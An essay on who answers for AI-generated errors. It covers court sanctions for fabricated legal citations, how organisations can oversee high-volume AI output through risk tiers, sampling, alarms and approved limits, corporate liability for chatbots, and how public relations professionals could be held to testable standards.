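A leading decision, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, comes from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) ordered the lawyer Heather Hersh to pay $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Most of the quotations were attributed to real cases. Elrod notes that the problem now often takes this form, which is harder to spot than a fake case because confirming that the case exists doesn't reveal it.

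Hersh first blamed publicly available versions of the cases and didn't mention AI. The judges searched the summaries on the free databases she named and couldn't find the quotations. She admitted using AI only after they asked her directly, and claimed it had just helped her organise her arguments. They didn't believe her, and Elrod wrote that a more candid lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction.

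The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. The court dropped the proposal after many commenters argued that existing rules already required accurate filings, and Elrod maintains that those rules are adequate.

A good practical argument for her position is that lawyers don't always know where a citation came from. Head Topics reports that in 2026 an English prosecutor cited a non-existent case that an AI tool had generated during an internet search. An Oregon lawyer whose office banned AI for legal research blamed an "unverified search engine" that his staff had used. Either lawyer might have certified in good faith that no AI was involved. Both would have caught the errors if they had followed a duty to read every cited case.

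A client can lose a case because of a lawyer's unchecked citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in the brief didn't exist, and he filed more false citations after the court challenged him. Judge Failla entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

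### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. By 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The earlier figures below come from Charlotin's page and from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

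| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total is still growing quickly, but additions seem to have levelled off at about five a day. That rate may reflect how fast Charlotin can process decisions, since he also adds older ones when he learns of them.

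The database shows that the problem is widespread and that courts now deal with it routinely, but it can't show whether lawyers have become more careless. More people use AI than in 2023, so the count would have risen even if the same share of AI-assisted filings contained invented cases. Judges and opponents also know what to look for, and people report decisions to Charlotin. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because better detection would also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But hardly anyone checks the citations in old briefs.

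Many entries don't involve lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis in which 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. When Elrod wrote in February 2026, the database contained 239 US cases involving lawyers. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 confirmed or suspected entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers and their teams. Lee warns that his figures don't establish how often each group makes errors, because that would require knowing how many documents each group filed with AI's help. Without those error rates, the figures can't show whether professional duties work.

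*Johnson v. Dunn* is unusual because it includes a count of all the citations checked, not only the fabricated ones. Butler Snow hired another firm to check the citations in cases where the lawyers involved had appeared since April 2023. That firm's 28 reviewers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. The lawyers were one team at a well-resourced firm, so the result is weak evidence about lawyers in general. But it suggests that invented citations can be rare even where nobody checks a supervisor's additions, and reviewers are particularly likely to miss rare errors.

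Charlotin's database also can't include the invented cases that lawyers delete before filing, which are the signing duty's successes.

### Why sanctions haven't ended the problem

A lawyer who skips the check will usually avoid a sanction, because most documents contain no invented cases and courts don't catch every one that does. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours of her time, worth $900. If an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing a false citation, and a false citation has a 50% chance of being discovered, skipping the check carries a 5% risk of a sanction. A $5,000 fine then costs her $250 on average, much less than the check. If she would also lose a client worth $100,000, the average cost rises to $5,250. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real odds, but they support Manasco's preference for removing lawyers from the case over fining them.

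Invented cases can be missed or caught late. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces an Oregon decision about a brief from November 2024 with at least 15 invented cases. The judges discovered them while preparing for oral argument and fined the lawyer in March 2026. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes an appeal in which the government's lawyers missed two non-existent cases in their opponent's brief. The court said that this gave it "pause", though less than the original error did.

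Legal Reader describes courts responding to similar errors with penalties ranging from a warning to suspension, and suggests that this variation may encourage some people to take risks.

Lawyers often cite their workload to explain why they didn't check AI output. The Oregon lawyer said he had been seriously ill, had run out of deadline extensions and had left research to his staff. The California lawyer was busy with a trial and left the checking to a paralegal. Lawyers give these explanations when they are hoping for leniency, and the Oregon judges didn't accept all of that lawyer's account as fact. But a heavier fine won't give an overworked lawyer more time to check, so she also needs the option of filing late or taking on fewer cases.

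Some lawyers also trust the tool too much. Reeves told the Alabama court that he had first used ChatGPT for questions about diet, travel and colleges, and later for background research at work. Nothing suggests that these uses had gone badly. His firm had warned him that AI output could look perfectly researched and be entirely wrong, but he may have given more weight to his own experience. The threat of punishment does little to make lawyers check output they already believe is correct.

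### What communicators lack

A lawyer needs a licence, which a regulator can suspend or remove, so the consequences of a false citation can follow her to her next firm. Press officers in Britain and the United States need no licence, and one who loses her job over an invented study can take another elsewhere. A licence also makes a refusal harder to get around, which is one of Kraakman's conditions for a useful gatekeeper. A client whose lawyer refuses to cite a doubtful case can hire another, but the new lawyer has the same duty. If a press officer refuses to cite a doubtful study, the colleague who stands in for her may have no such duty.

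Lawyers also have opponents who receive every document and have the motive and skill to find errors in it. The prisoner's lawyers in Alabama reported the false citations eight days after Cranford filed the first motion. A press release has no such opponent. Journalists may be sceptical of it, but they have other stories to write, and many will ignore a release they don't trust. Deloitte's invented references were discovered because an academic happened to know the literature.

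Finally, a judge can demand an explanation and test it. On a Friday, Judge Manasco ordered the lawyers to explain themselves in writing by Monday afternoon, and she questioned them in court that Wednesday. A press officer, by contrast, usually answers only to her employer, in private.

Judges can also fail to check AI output. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's order that contained a non-existent decision, invented passages of legislation and statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used generative AI. The judge's decision was still subject to review, and in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction in the case and reassigned it to another judge.

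The facts communicators use can also be harder to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a few minutes, but an outsider who doubts the figure in the pump company's press release may have no way to test it, because only the company has its sales accounts.

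## What oversight can be when no one reads every output

Courts can require a lawyer to read every brief she signs because one lawyer files few enough to read them all. An organisation that uses AI can produce more text than its staff have time to check. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) describes the effect on reviewers, drawing on a panel discussion with people from industry. With AI, a writer can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject she doesn't know, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. The writer used to do about 80% of the work on a report but now does less than 20%, and the reviewer does the rest. One panellist compared reviewing to "drinking from a firehose", and some reviewers cope by letting some problems pass.

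These are rough estimates from a conversation, but simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week for checking. A 50-page report with four factual claims per page contains 200 claims. At two minutes per claim, checking one report takes her six hours and 40 minutes, so she can check four and a half reports a week. A writer who needs half an hour per report produces that many in a little over two hours. In 30 hours he would produce 60 reports, and to get through them all in a week, the reviewer could spend only 36 seconds on each page.

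Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford studied code review at one mid-sized company. The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as AI wrote more of them, according to IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

For reports, the best solution is often to write fewer, since hardly any organisation has readers for 60 a week. Customer service is different because customers decide how many questions to ask. Suppose the pump company has an AI agent that sends 10,000 replies a week. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or 11 full-time reviewers. If the company has only one, she might divide her week like this:

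| Task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving high-risk replies before they go out | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Checking a random sample of the other replies | 300 | 2 | 10 |
| Following up complaints and alarms | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Revising the agent's limits and approved texts | – | – | 5 |

More than 9,500 replies a week still go out without anyone reading them. Whether the company oversees those replies depends on how well it does the four tasks.

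### Risk tiers

An organisation uses risk tiers when it decides in advance which kinds of output need a person's approval before release. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, currently requires a qualified supervisor to approve most promotional messages that go to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes letting each firm decide for itself which categories need prior approval, partly because AI can produce so many messages so quickly.

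Firms would have to consider eight factors, including how complex the product is, how qualified the author is, whether the message recommends an investment or contains performance figures, and whether similar messages have caused problems before. A firm that stopped approving everything in advance would remain fully responsible for every message, and would have to train its staff, monitor what they send and keep evidence of both.

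FINRA's figures suggest that sorting can work. Between 2023 and 2025, brokers sent it 4,501 messages for review before first use, and 24% broke its standards. Firms in their first year sent 29% of these messages but more than 80% of the faulty ones. A reviewer who could read only a third of the messages would find far more faulty ones by starting with the new firms than by picking at random. The figures also show the limits of prior approval. FINRA found fault with 10% of the nearly 173,000 messages that firms filed after first use, although a supervisor should have approved every one.

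The pump company also has to consider how much harm an error would do. The agent may often get opening hours wrong and only rarely tell a customer that he can open the motor housing while the pump is plugged in, but the second error could kill him.

Organisations that set their own tiers have a motive to put too much in the lowest one. FINRA accepts that its proposal may reduce oversight of some messages, but predicts no material loss of protection for investors. Software usually has to do the sorting, and it can also put individual messages in the wrong tier. A customer who writes that his pump "tingles" when he touches it is probably describing an electrical fault, but he hasn't used any of the obvious words. The reviewer therefore needs to check the lowest tier for wrongly sorted messages as well as wrong answers.

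### Random sampling

The reviewer can estimate how many of the unapproved replies are faulty by checking a random sample. Suppose she checks 300 and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this happening would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A rate much above 1% is therefore unlikely, but 1% itself is still possible, and it would mean 100 faulty replies in 10,000. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after *n* randomly chosen outputs without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Four clean weeks, or 1,200 replies, would bring the limit down to 0.25%, provided that the system and the customers' questions stayed the same.

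The rule assumes that she recognises every faulty reply she reads. If she detects only a fraction *d* of them, the limit becomes roughly 3/(*nd*). At a detection rate of 50%, the true error rate could be as high as 2% even if she finds no faults in 300 replies. At the 39% that the programmers achieved for hidden defects, it could be as high as about 2.6%. A company can measure its reviewer's detection rate by planting errors. If it reports a clean sample without knowing that rate, it is probably overstating how good its system is.

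The sample also has to be random. Replies that customers complained about will make the agent look worse than it is, and the first 300 on a Monday morning may all concern the same delivery problem. Even a random sample can easily miss rare dangers. If ten of the 10,000 replies contain dangerous advice, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including any of them. The company should put subjects where bad advice could be dangerous in the tier that needs approval, or sample them separately and much more heavily.

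A reviewer who samples replies after they are sent finds errors too late to stop them. The company can still help the affected customers by searching its records for similar replies and writing to everyone who received one.

### Approving limits instead of messages

People can also decide earlier, by approving what the agent may say. FINRA has a modest version of this for certain material that brokers must file with it. FINRA sees the wording when a fund company first files a fact sheet, and doesn't require the company to file later versions that only update the statistics.

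The pump company could similarly approve a dozen texts on subjects such as warranties, returns and electrical safety, and let the agent choose among them. The reviewer then has time to go through each text with an engineer or a lawyer. But a mistake in an approved text is repeated every time the agent sends it. The agent may also send a correct text to the wrong person, such as the two-year warranty to someone whose pump has a one-year warranty, so the reviewer still needs to check a sample of the agent's choices.

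Limits on an agent's actions are most reliable when the agent can't break them. A written instruction never to refund more than £50 works only if the agent follows it, whereas payment software can reject any larger refund. The software should also cap the daily total, or the agent could give away thousands of pounds £50 at a time. Someone has to revisit these limits as customers ask new questions.

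### Alarms and the power to halt

With an alarm, a person decides after something has gone wrong. The company could set one to go off when complaints double, when a reply contains a price that isn't in the price list, or when an AI checker disagrees with the agent unusually often.

How much harm an alarm prevents depends on how quickly someone responds. At 10,000 replies a week, the agent sends about 60 an hour. Suppose an update on Friday at 6 p.m. makes it misstate the warranty in 5% of replies. If nobody looks at the alarm until Monday at 9 a.m., about 190 customers will receive the wrong terms. If someone on duty halts the agent within an hour, about three will. The person on duty must be allowed to halt the agent without first finding a manager, and should practise doing so, because an untested stop button may not work.

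The company also needs a plan for the customers who are still waiting. From 1 January 2027, California businesses will have to try to connect a customer using a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company that has dismissed most of its telephone staff may hesitate to halt its agent. Its remaining staff may also be tired. In an illustrative scenario in Thoughtworks' *Beyond the quick-win*, a chatbot takes over the easy queries, and staff who spend all day on the hard ones begin to make more mistakes.

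### An AI agent that answers the public

Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, warns that AI agents lack tacit knowledge and may be less transparent and predictable than ordinary supervision assumes. A new employee would probably hesitate before promising a hospital a free replacement pump by Friday, even if nobody had told her not to. The company can't count on the agent to hesitate, so it has to spell out what needs a person's approval. A reasonable division for the pump company might be:

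| What the agent is asked to do | What it may do alone | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Give opening hours or the status of an order | Answer from the company's database | Afterwards, by sampling |
| Explain a warranty or the right to return a pump | Send an approved text | Before, by approving the text, and afterwards by sampling |
| Refund a customer | Pay up to £50 if the order qualifies | Before, for anything larger or outside the policy |
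| Help with a possible electrical fault | Tell the customer to switch off the power at the mains and keep away from the pump | Immediately, when the agent transfers the customer to a technician |
| Admit fault, settle a claim or answer a journalist | Acknowledge the message | Before every reply |

Messages in the last row need prior approval even though they are few and may be easy to write. An admission of fault can bind the company, and a journalist may print a reply before anyone can withdraw it.

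None of this works without records. In a comment supporting FINRA's proposal, Arroyave, a practitioner, argues that supervision begins with capturing messages, before anyone reviews them, and that the proposal underestimates the cost of doing so. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and track which version of the model they used and when. The pump company should also record which approved text the agent chose, what information it looked up, what it did and who approved its current limits. After the faulty update on Friday, these records would let the company find the 190 customers. Without them, it could only publish a general correction, which some of those customers might miss.

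### Who answers for a reply nobody read

An organisation is usually responsible for its AI's output, even if no one has read it. Aesthetify, a German beauty company, used a chatbot on its website to book appointments and answer questions. The chatbot told people that the two doctors who manage the company were specialists in "plastic and aesthetic surgery" and in "aesthetic medicine", titles that neither held. A consumer organisation took the matter to the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which prohibited the claims on 12 May 2026. The judgment wasn't yet final in June, when Eckert (2026) described it in *Liability for AI*. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the court held the doctors responsible for the chatbot's statements regardless of the data behind them, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

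Air Canada had made a similar argument in 2024, after its chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after booking. A Canadian tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars. *AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha) explains that the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Under that test, a record of careful sampling might help a company. It would probably have helped Aesthetify much less, if the court in that case reasoned as strictly as DLA Piper reports.

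In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), asks them to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges and to correct problems quickly, but it does not specify how many exchanges to review. According to Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026), English courts have yet to settle how often a company should audit a chatbot or how much oversight is reasonable.

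A warning that AI makes mistakes may not protect the company either. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

Nobody inside the organisation can be the accountable gatekeeper for a reply that nobody approved, but someone can be the gatekeeper for the agent that wrote it. The pump company could require its head of customer service to approve the agent's limits and every new version, and give her the power to withdraw it. If the agent misstates a warranty, her director can ask why it was allowed to describe warranties in its own words, when anyone last sampled such replies, and how long it ran after the first complaint. She can answer these questions without having read the reply. The reviewer who checked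 300 replies should answer only for those, because blaming her for the rest would put her in a moral crumple zone.

Sometimes a senior person has to answer publicly for an AI's mistake. In April 2025, an AI support bot at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, invented a policy limiting customers to one device, and a co-founder publicly corrected the error, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

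### Outputs beyond the reviewer's knowledge

Reading a reply doesn't help if the reviewer can't judge it. Suppose a factory asks the pump company's agent whether a rubber seal can withstand a particular cleaning acid. The agent says it can, up to a concentration of 20%. A reviewer with no training in chemistry approves the reply, the seal fails and acid injures a worker.

On one view, the reviewer can be accountable because she chose to approve something she didn't understand. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, discusses a friend who passes on false information and excuses himself by pointing out that anyone can be wrong. According to the essay, he still owes an apology, because someone so worried about error should have retracted the statement or never made it. On this view, the reviewer should refuse to approve what she doesn't understand, which she can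 do without knowing any chemistry.

The opposing view is that accountability requires a real chance to get the answer right. The technology critic Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which AI does the work and a person has to catch its mistakes. *Your Boss Loves AI — But You’re the One Grading Its Work* (Torres, 2026) summarises Doctorow's complaint that such people take the blame for errors they weren't equipped to prevent, and can't fully verify the output without redoing the work. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, too, someone without epistemic access isn't morally responsible for the outcome.

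The two views conflict less than they seem to. The reviewer couldn't have known that 20% was wrong, so it is unfair to blame her for the chemistry error. But if she could have sent the question to an engineer, it is fair to ask her why she didn't. If the company had no engineer available and expected her to clear 100 replies by Friday, the manager who arranged her work has more to explain than she does.

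This solution fails if she had no reason to doubt herself. She may have approved dozens of correct replies about seals and come to think she understood them. Her blame then depends on whether a sensible person in her job would have noticed the difference, and the company shares the blame if it never told her which subjects to pass on. Tate and Yang see a related danger when experts resign and their replacements are more junior colleagues, who trust AI text more readily. A company that promotes one of these colleagues to reviewer can't expect her to recognise when a subject is beyond her, because she never had the expert's knowledge.

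In the hardest cases, no available expert can judge the output either. The company could still compensate the injured worker, but that wouldn't explain its decision. It can, however, test the claim without following the reasoning behind it, for example by leaving seals in the acid for a month. If 300 seals survive, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. That may be acceptable for a garden pump, but not for one that moves acid past people all day. The head of customer service can answer for the decision whether to take that risk, even if she could never have worked out the concentration herself.

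## How professional communicators could be held to a standard

Professional bodies for public relations have advised their members on generative AI since 2023. The International Public Relations Association (IPRA) adopted guidelines that October. *Promise & Pitfalls* (Staley, Dvorak et al., 2023), a guide to using AI ethically for members of the Public Relations Society of America (PRSA), followed a month later. These bodies have published much more since, but a press officer who ignored all of it would seldom face consequences.

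Some of the advice is too vague to test. A duty is testable if someone with access to a company's records could establish whether its press officer met it. "Correct errors promptly" is nearly testable, because errors and corrections have dates. "Serve the public interest" is only an aspiration, because the press officer and her critics can sincerely disagree about what the public interest is.

### What the professional bodies ask for

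The PRSA updated its AI ethics guide in October 2025. PRNEWS's *PRSA Updates AI Ethics Guidelines for 2025* (2025), by a PRSA board member who helped with the update, reports that under the guide it is ethical to draft a press release with AI if the release is accurate, a human has reviewed it and it follows the PRSA's code of ethics. These conditions don't specify what a reviewer has to do, so the pump company's press officer could claim to have reviewed a release after reading it once. The accuracy condition is much stricter. Taken literally, it would make her conduct unethical even if she checked every figure and misread only one.

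The guide also tells members to disclose AI's role when AI significantly influenced the content, especially if this could affect trust. Disclosure may not be necessary if AI only supported someone's thinking and a person meaningfully shaped the result. But the person judging whether their own contribution was meaningful would often rather not disclose AI's role.

PRSA's *Member Mondays Recap* (2026) quotes Michael Cherenson, a speaker at one of its webinars, as saying that "responsibility remains with the professional". This rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which professional is responsible when one person writes the prompt, another edits the draft and a third approves it.

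In July 2026, the PRSA added an advisory on AI agents, ESA 22. *AI Can Act. Communicators Are Still Accountable* (Bagdade and Skogrand, 2026), a post for the PRSA's Minnesota chapter, says the advisory centres on transparency, accountability, accuracy, fairness, human oversight and public trust. The post adds that organisations should establish where a person has to approve a message before an agent sends it. An outsider could test whether a company has such a rule, but a company could follow this advice by requiring approval for almost nothing. A note under the post states that AI helped to draft it and that human communicators vetted, edited and approved it. Although both authors are named, readers can't tell what either of them checked.

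In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR) published a guide in June 2026 with a checklist for assessing tools, reviewing output and deciding whether to publish it. CIPR (2026) announced the guide as suitable for briefing teams and clients. The institute's chief executive gives more concrete advice in *AI can do the work. It cannot be accountable for the result* (McCapra, 2026). He tells organisations to make a named person accountable for anything that reaches a customer, employee or investor. He also wants a second check for anything involving money or legal rights, and reviewers who know enough to recognise when AI is wrong. He warns that oversight is "not just a formal sign-off protocol".

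The CIPR's test for disclosure, as McCapra describes it, is stricter than Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act. If AI wrote the substance of a text and a person reviewed it, the organisation should disclose this wherever readers would assume that a human wrote it. A company could therefore review an AI-written press release thoroughly enough to avoid the EU label and still need to disclose AI's role under the CIPR's test.

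The CIPR's guide is based on the Venice Pledge, seven principles that the Global Alliance, a worldwide federation of PR associations, drew up in May 2025. Ayodele (2025), in *AI, Ethics, and the Soul of Public Relations*, lists them as ethics first, human-led governance, personal and organisational responsibility, transparency, education, an active global voice, and a human-centred approach that serves the common good. He takes responsibility to include diligent fact-checking. Twenty-four associations signed the pledge, and according to the Global Alliance's *Responsible AI Principles for the PR and Communication Profession*, its members agree to the principles when they renew their membership. The pledge therefore commits the associations, and each has to decide what to require of a press officer.

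IPRA published its advice in *Ethical Standards and Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Verčič, Selaković and colleagues, 2025), the nineteenth in its occasional "Gold Paper" series. The paper draws on three rounds of questions to 79 senior practitioners. It proposes seven standards, the first of which is to do no harm, and recommends that practitioners have "decisive authority" over AI-generated content in communication materials. This authority is close to the power to refuse, but a press officer's employer has to grant it, and the recommendation doesn't address employers.

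Verčič and colleagues reprint IPRA's 2023 guidelines, which are easier to test than their own new standards. Under the guidelines, practitioners should decide in advance whether an external message will use AI content. They should disclose any such content, have people with relevant expertise check its facts, and promptly correct any misinformation. The expert fact-checking requirement resembles the European Commission's minimum for human review, but IPRA adopted it almost three years earlier.

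In August 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as unvetted source material, subject to the agency's usual sourcing standards. An editor can easily check whether a journalist followed this rule by asking where else they confirmed a fact. A press office could adopt the same rule for its drafts.

| Duty | Could someone test it? |
|---|---|
| Name the person accountable for a text | Yes |
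| Have people with relevant expertise check the facts | Yes, if the company records who checked what |
| Treat AI output as unvetted source material | Yes, if the writer keeps her other sources |
| Correct errors promptly | Mostly, but "promptly" needs a deadline |
| Decide which of an AI agent's messages need approval | Yes, but the company can choose very few |
| Disclose AI use that could affect trust | Rarely, because it depends on the writer's judgement |
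| Do no harm, or serve the common good | No |

PRSA's *Why PR Is Poised to Lead in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a similar result from graduate research on four bodies, including the PRSA, the CIPR and IPRA. They largely agreed on principles such as transparency and human oversight, but were much less clear about how organisations should apply them. In *Bridging AI ethics between communication and computer science*, Li, Zhou and Cheng cite the harsher criticism that AI ethics guidelines are performative and superficial. That criticism seems unfair to IPRA's rule on fact-checking, but it fits the promises to do no harm.

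### What happens to members who break a code

A testable duty achieves little if nobody checks whether people meet it. PRSA's *Ethics for an Evolving Profession* states that "emphasis on enforcement of the Code has been eliminated". PRSA can still expel a member, but only after a government agency has sanctioned her or a court has convicted her for conduct that breaks the code. It says it is a voluntary organisation with no legal power to punish and is unlikely to seek any.

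The code's duties are fairly demanding. Members must investigate the accuracy of information they release for others and promptly correct errors they are responsible for. One of its examples of misconduct is a member who finds inaccurate information on a website or in a media kit and leaves it there. But an invented university study in a press release will hardly ever lead to a conviction, so a press officer who knowingly left it uncorrected would almost certainly remain a member.

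The CIPR says it holds its members accountable through a code of conduct and a searchable public register. A client can at least look up a press officer before hiring her. But the CIPR has only about 11,000 members, and nobody needs to join it to work in PR, so a practitioner who loses her membership can go on writing press releases.

Accountants use very similar language about AI. CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026), from a committee of British and Irish accountancy bodies, reminds professional accountants that they can't abdicate responsibility for what their AI tools produce. But accountants face different consequences if they try, because a chartered accountant who loses her membership also loses her title, and she can't sign a company's statutory audit without registration.

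### Bell Pottinger

Expulsion can still do serious damage. In 2016 Bell Pottinger, one of Britain's best-known PR firms, took on work for a company owned by the Guptas, a wealthy family close to South Africa's then president, Jacob Zuma. Its campaign attacked "economic apartheid", and critics accused the firm of stirring up racial tension to distract people from corruption allegations against the family. South Africa's main opposition party complained to the Public Relations and Communications Association (PRCA), the firm's British trade body.

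The PRCA expelled Bell Pottinger in September 2017 and barred it from applying to rejoin for at least five years. It couldn't fine the firm or stop it from trading. But clients were already leaving, more left after the expulsion, and the firm went into administration about a week later.

Every client learned from the expulsion that the firm's peers had judged its conduct indefensible. Nobody can know how much this added to the effect of the scandal, which newspapers in two countries had covered for months. The case also involved a deliberate campaign and a determined complainant. An invented study in a pump company's press release would involve neither, so the PRCA would probably never hear of it. The sanction applied only to the firm, so Bell Pottinger's staff could still take jobs at other agencies.

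### Licensing in Nigeria and Brazil

Some countries regulate public relations by law. Nigeria's institute of public relations, which signed the Venice Pledge, has had statutory power since 1990 to register and discipline practitioners. A 1967 Brazilian law reserves the profession for people with the required qualification, who must register with a regional council.

If press officers needed a licence, as lawyers do, a regulator could revoke it, and their refusals would be harder to get around. But the law would have to define whose work needs a licence, which is much harder for press releases than for audits. In Brazil, journalists do much of the work of press offices. At the pump company, an engineer might write about a new motor on the company's website, and a sales manager might post about it on social media. Requiring both to have a licence would restrict a great deal of ordinary speech,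 but exempting them would allow the company to let them publish what the press officer refused to approve.

Edward Bernays, an early American public relations practitioner, campaigned unsuccessfully for licensing. A law that required Americans to obtain a licence before writing public statements would face a serious constitutional challenge on free speech grounds. And a licence only helps if someone reports a breach, because the regulator can see the published release but can't tell whether the press officer opened the accounts.

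### Comparing five routes

Employers, clients, courts and auditors can also hold communicators to a standard. These routes differ in who can find out that a communicator skipped a check, and in what happens to her or the company afterwards.

| Route | Who can detect a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership codes** | A reader or rival who notices an error and complains | Expulsion at most, and usually nothing |
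| **Licensing** | A regulator, normally after a complaint | Loss of the right to practise |
| **Employment and client contracts** | A director or client who asks for the records | A warning, dismissal, a refund or a lost contract |
| **Legal duties on publishers** | People harmed by the text, competitors and authorities | Damages or fines, mostly for the company |
| **Independent audit or certification** | An auditor who compares the records with the sources | Loss of a certificate |

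Contracts look like the best starting point because a director or client can require records before anything goes wrong and act on them the same day. A contract can also make a voluntary code binding. If the pump company writes IPRA's rule on fact-checking into the press officer's job description, she has to follow it even though she never joined IPRA.

Agencies need similar terms with their clients. Lasky and Richman (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Agency Work*, warn that an agency bears the full risk if its contract doesn't mention AI, and that its professional insurance may not cover AI-assisted work. They recommend making the agency responsible for what it delivers and for following an agreed review procedure, but not for how another company trained the AI model. They are lawyers with a PR practice, so they have reason to prefer limits on agencies' responsibility. But an agreed procedure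 also benefits the client, who can ask whether the agency followed it.

Lasky and Richman also want agencies to pass these duties on to freelancers and other suppliers. This would have helped with the Chicago Sun-Times reading list. If each contract had named the person who had to check the titles, each company that handled the list could have asked its supplier for evidence of the check.

The main weakness of contracts is that the employer or client may not want the check. A manager who has promised a release by four o'clock won't discipline the press officer for approving it too fast. Legal duties on publishers give the manager a reason to want the check. A false claim about a rival can lead to a defamation case, and authorities can punish misleading statements to investors or consumers. People who have lost money or reputation also have more motive to investigate than a casual reader.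 But many false statements don't harm anyone enough to make them sue. If the invented study only makes a good pump sound slightly better researched, the company will probably receive no complaints.

Independent audits could fill part of this gap. The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, already allows outside auditors to assess news organisations' editorial processes against a published standard. Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, though certification doesn't show that anyone checked a particular press release. Verčič and colleagues expect certification in ethical AI use to become more important for individual practitioners, but a course certificate shows even less about how they work under time pressure.

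An auditor of press releases would therefore have to open individual records and compare them with the sources. She is more likely to catch skipped checks if she spreads her work over many releases. Suppose that a press office skips the whole check for one release in ten and invents the records. If the auditor picks ten releases at random and traces five claims in each, the chance that she draws none of the unchecked releases is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If she traces the same number of claims but takes one from each of 50 releases, the chance falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Both figures assume that she recognises every invented record and that none happens to be right, so in practice she would miss more. She also needs to choose the releases herself, because a press office that knows which records she will open can fix them beforehand.

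Since the company pays the auditor, she has a reason to be lenient. A client could reduce this problem by paying for the audit of its agency, but there is no obvious outsider to pay for an audit of a company's own press office. None of the five routes is sufficient alone. The most workable arrangement combines a contract that requires records, occasional outside tests of their accuracy, and laws that make serious errors expensive for the company.

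### A standard that someone could test

Whichever route a company uses, it needs to specify what the press officer must do. The standard below has seven requirements, each of which produces evidence.

| Requirement | What an outsider would ask to see |
|---|---|
| **A named approver who can refuse** | Her name beside the release, and a rule that sends any dispute to someone outside her manager's control |
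| **Subject knowledge** | Who checked each kind of claim, and why that person could judge it |
| **Enough time per claim** | The number of claims, the time available and the time spent |
| **A source record** | The document, page and date that support each claim |
| **A frozen text** | An approved file that matches the published one, with a new approval for any change |
| **An error log** | The errors that people found before and after release, and how each one arose |
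| **Public corrections** | A dated correction on the same page, and a message to everyone who received the original |

Several of these come from professional bodies. PRCA's *AI Green Paper* (2026) calls for named individuals or teams to be responsible for AI-assisted work, and adds that verifying a text doesn't in itself make anyone accountable for it. The standard is stricter and requires an individual, because each member of a team can assume that another has checked.

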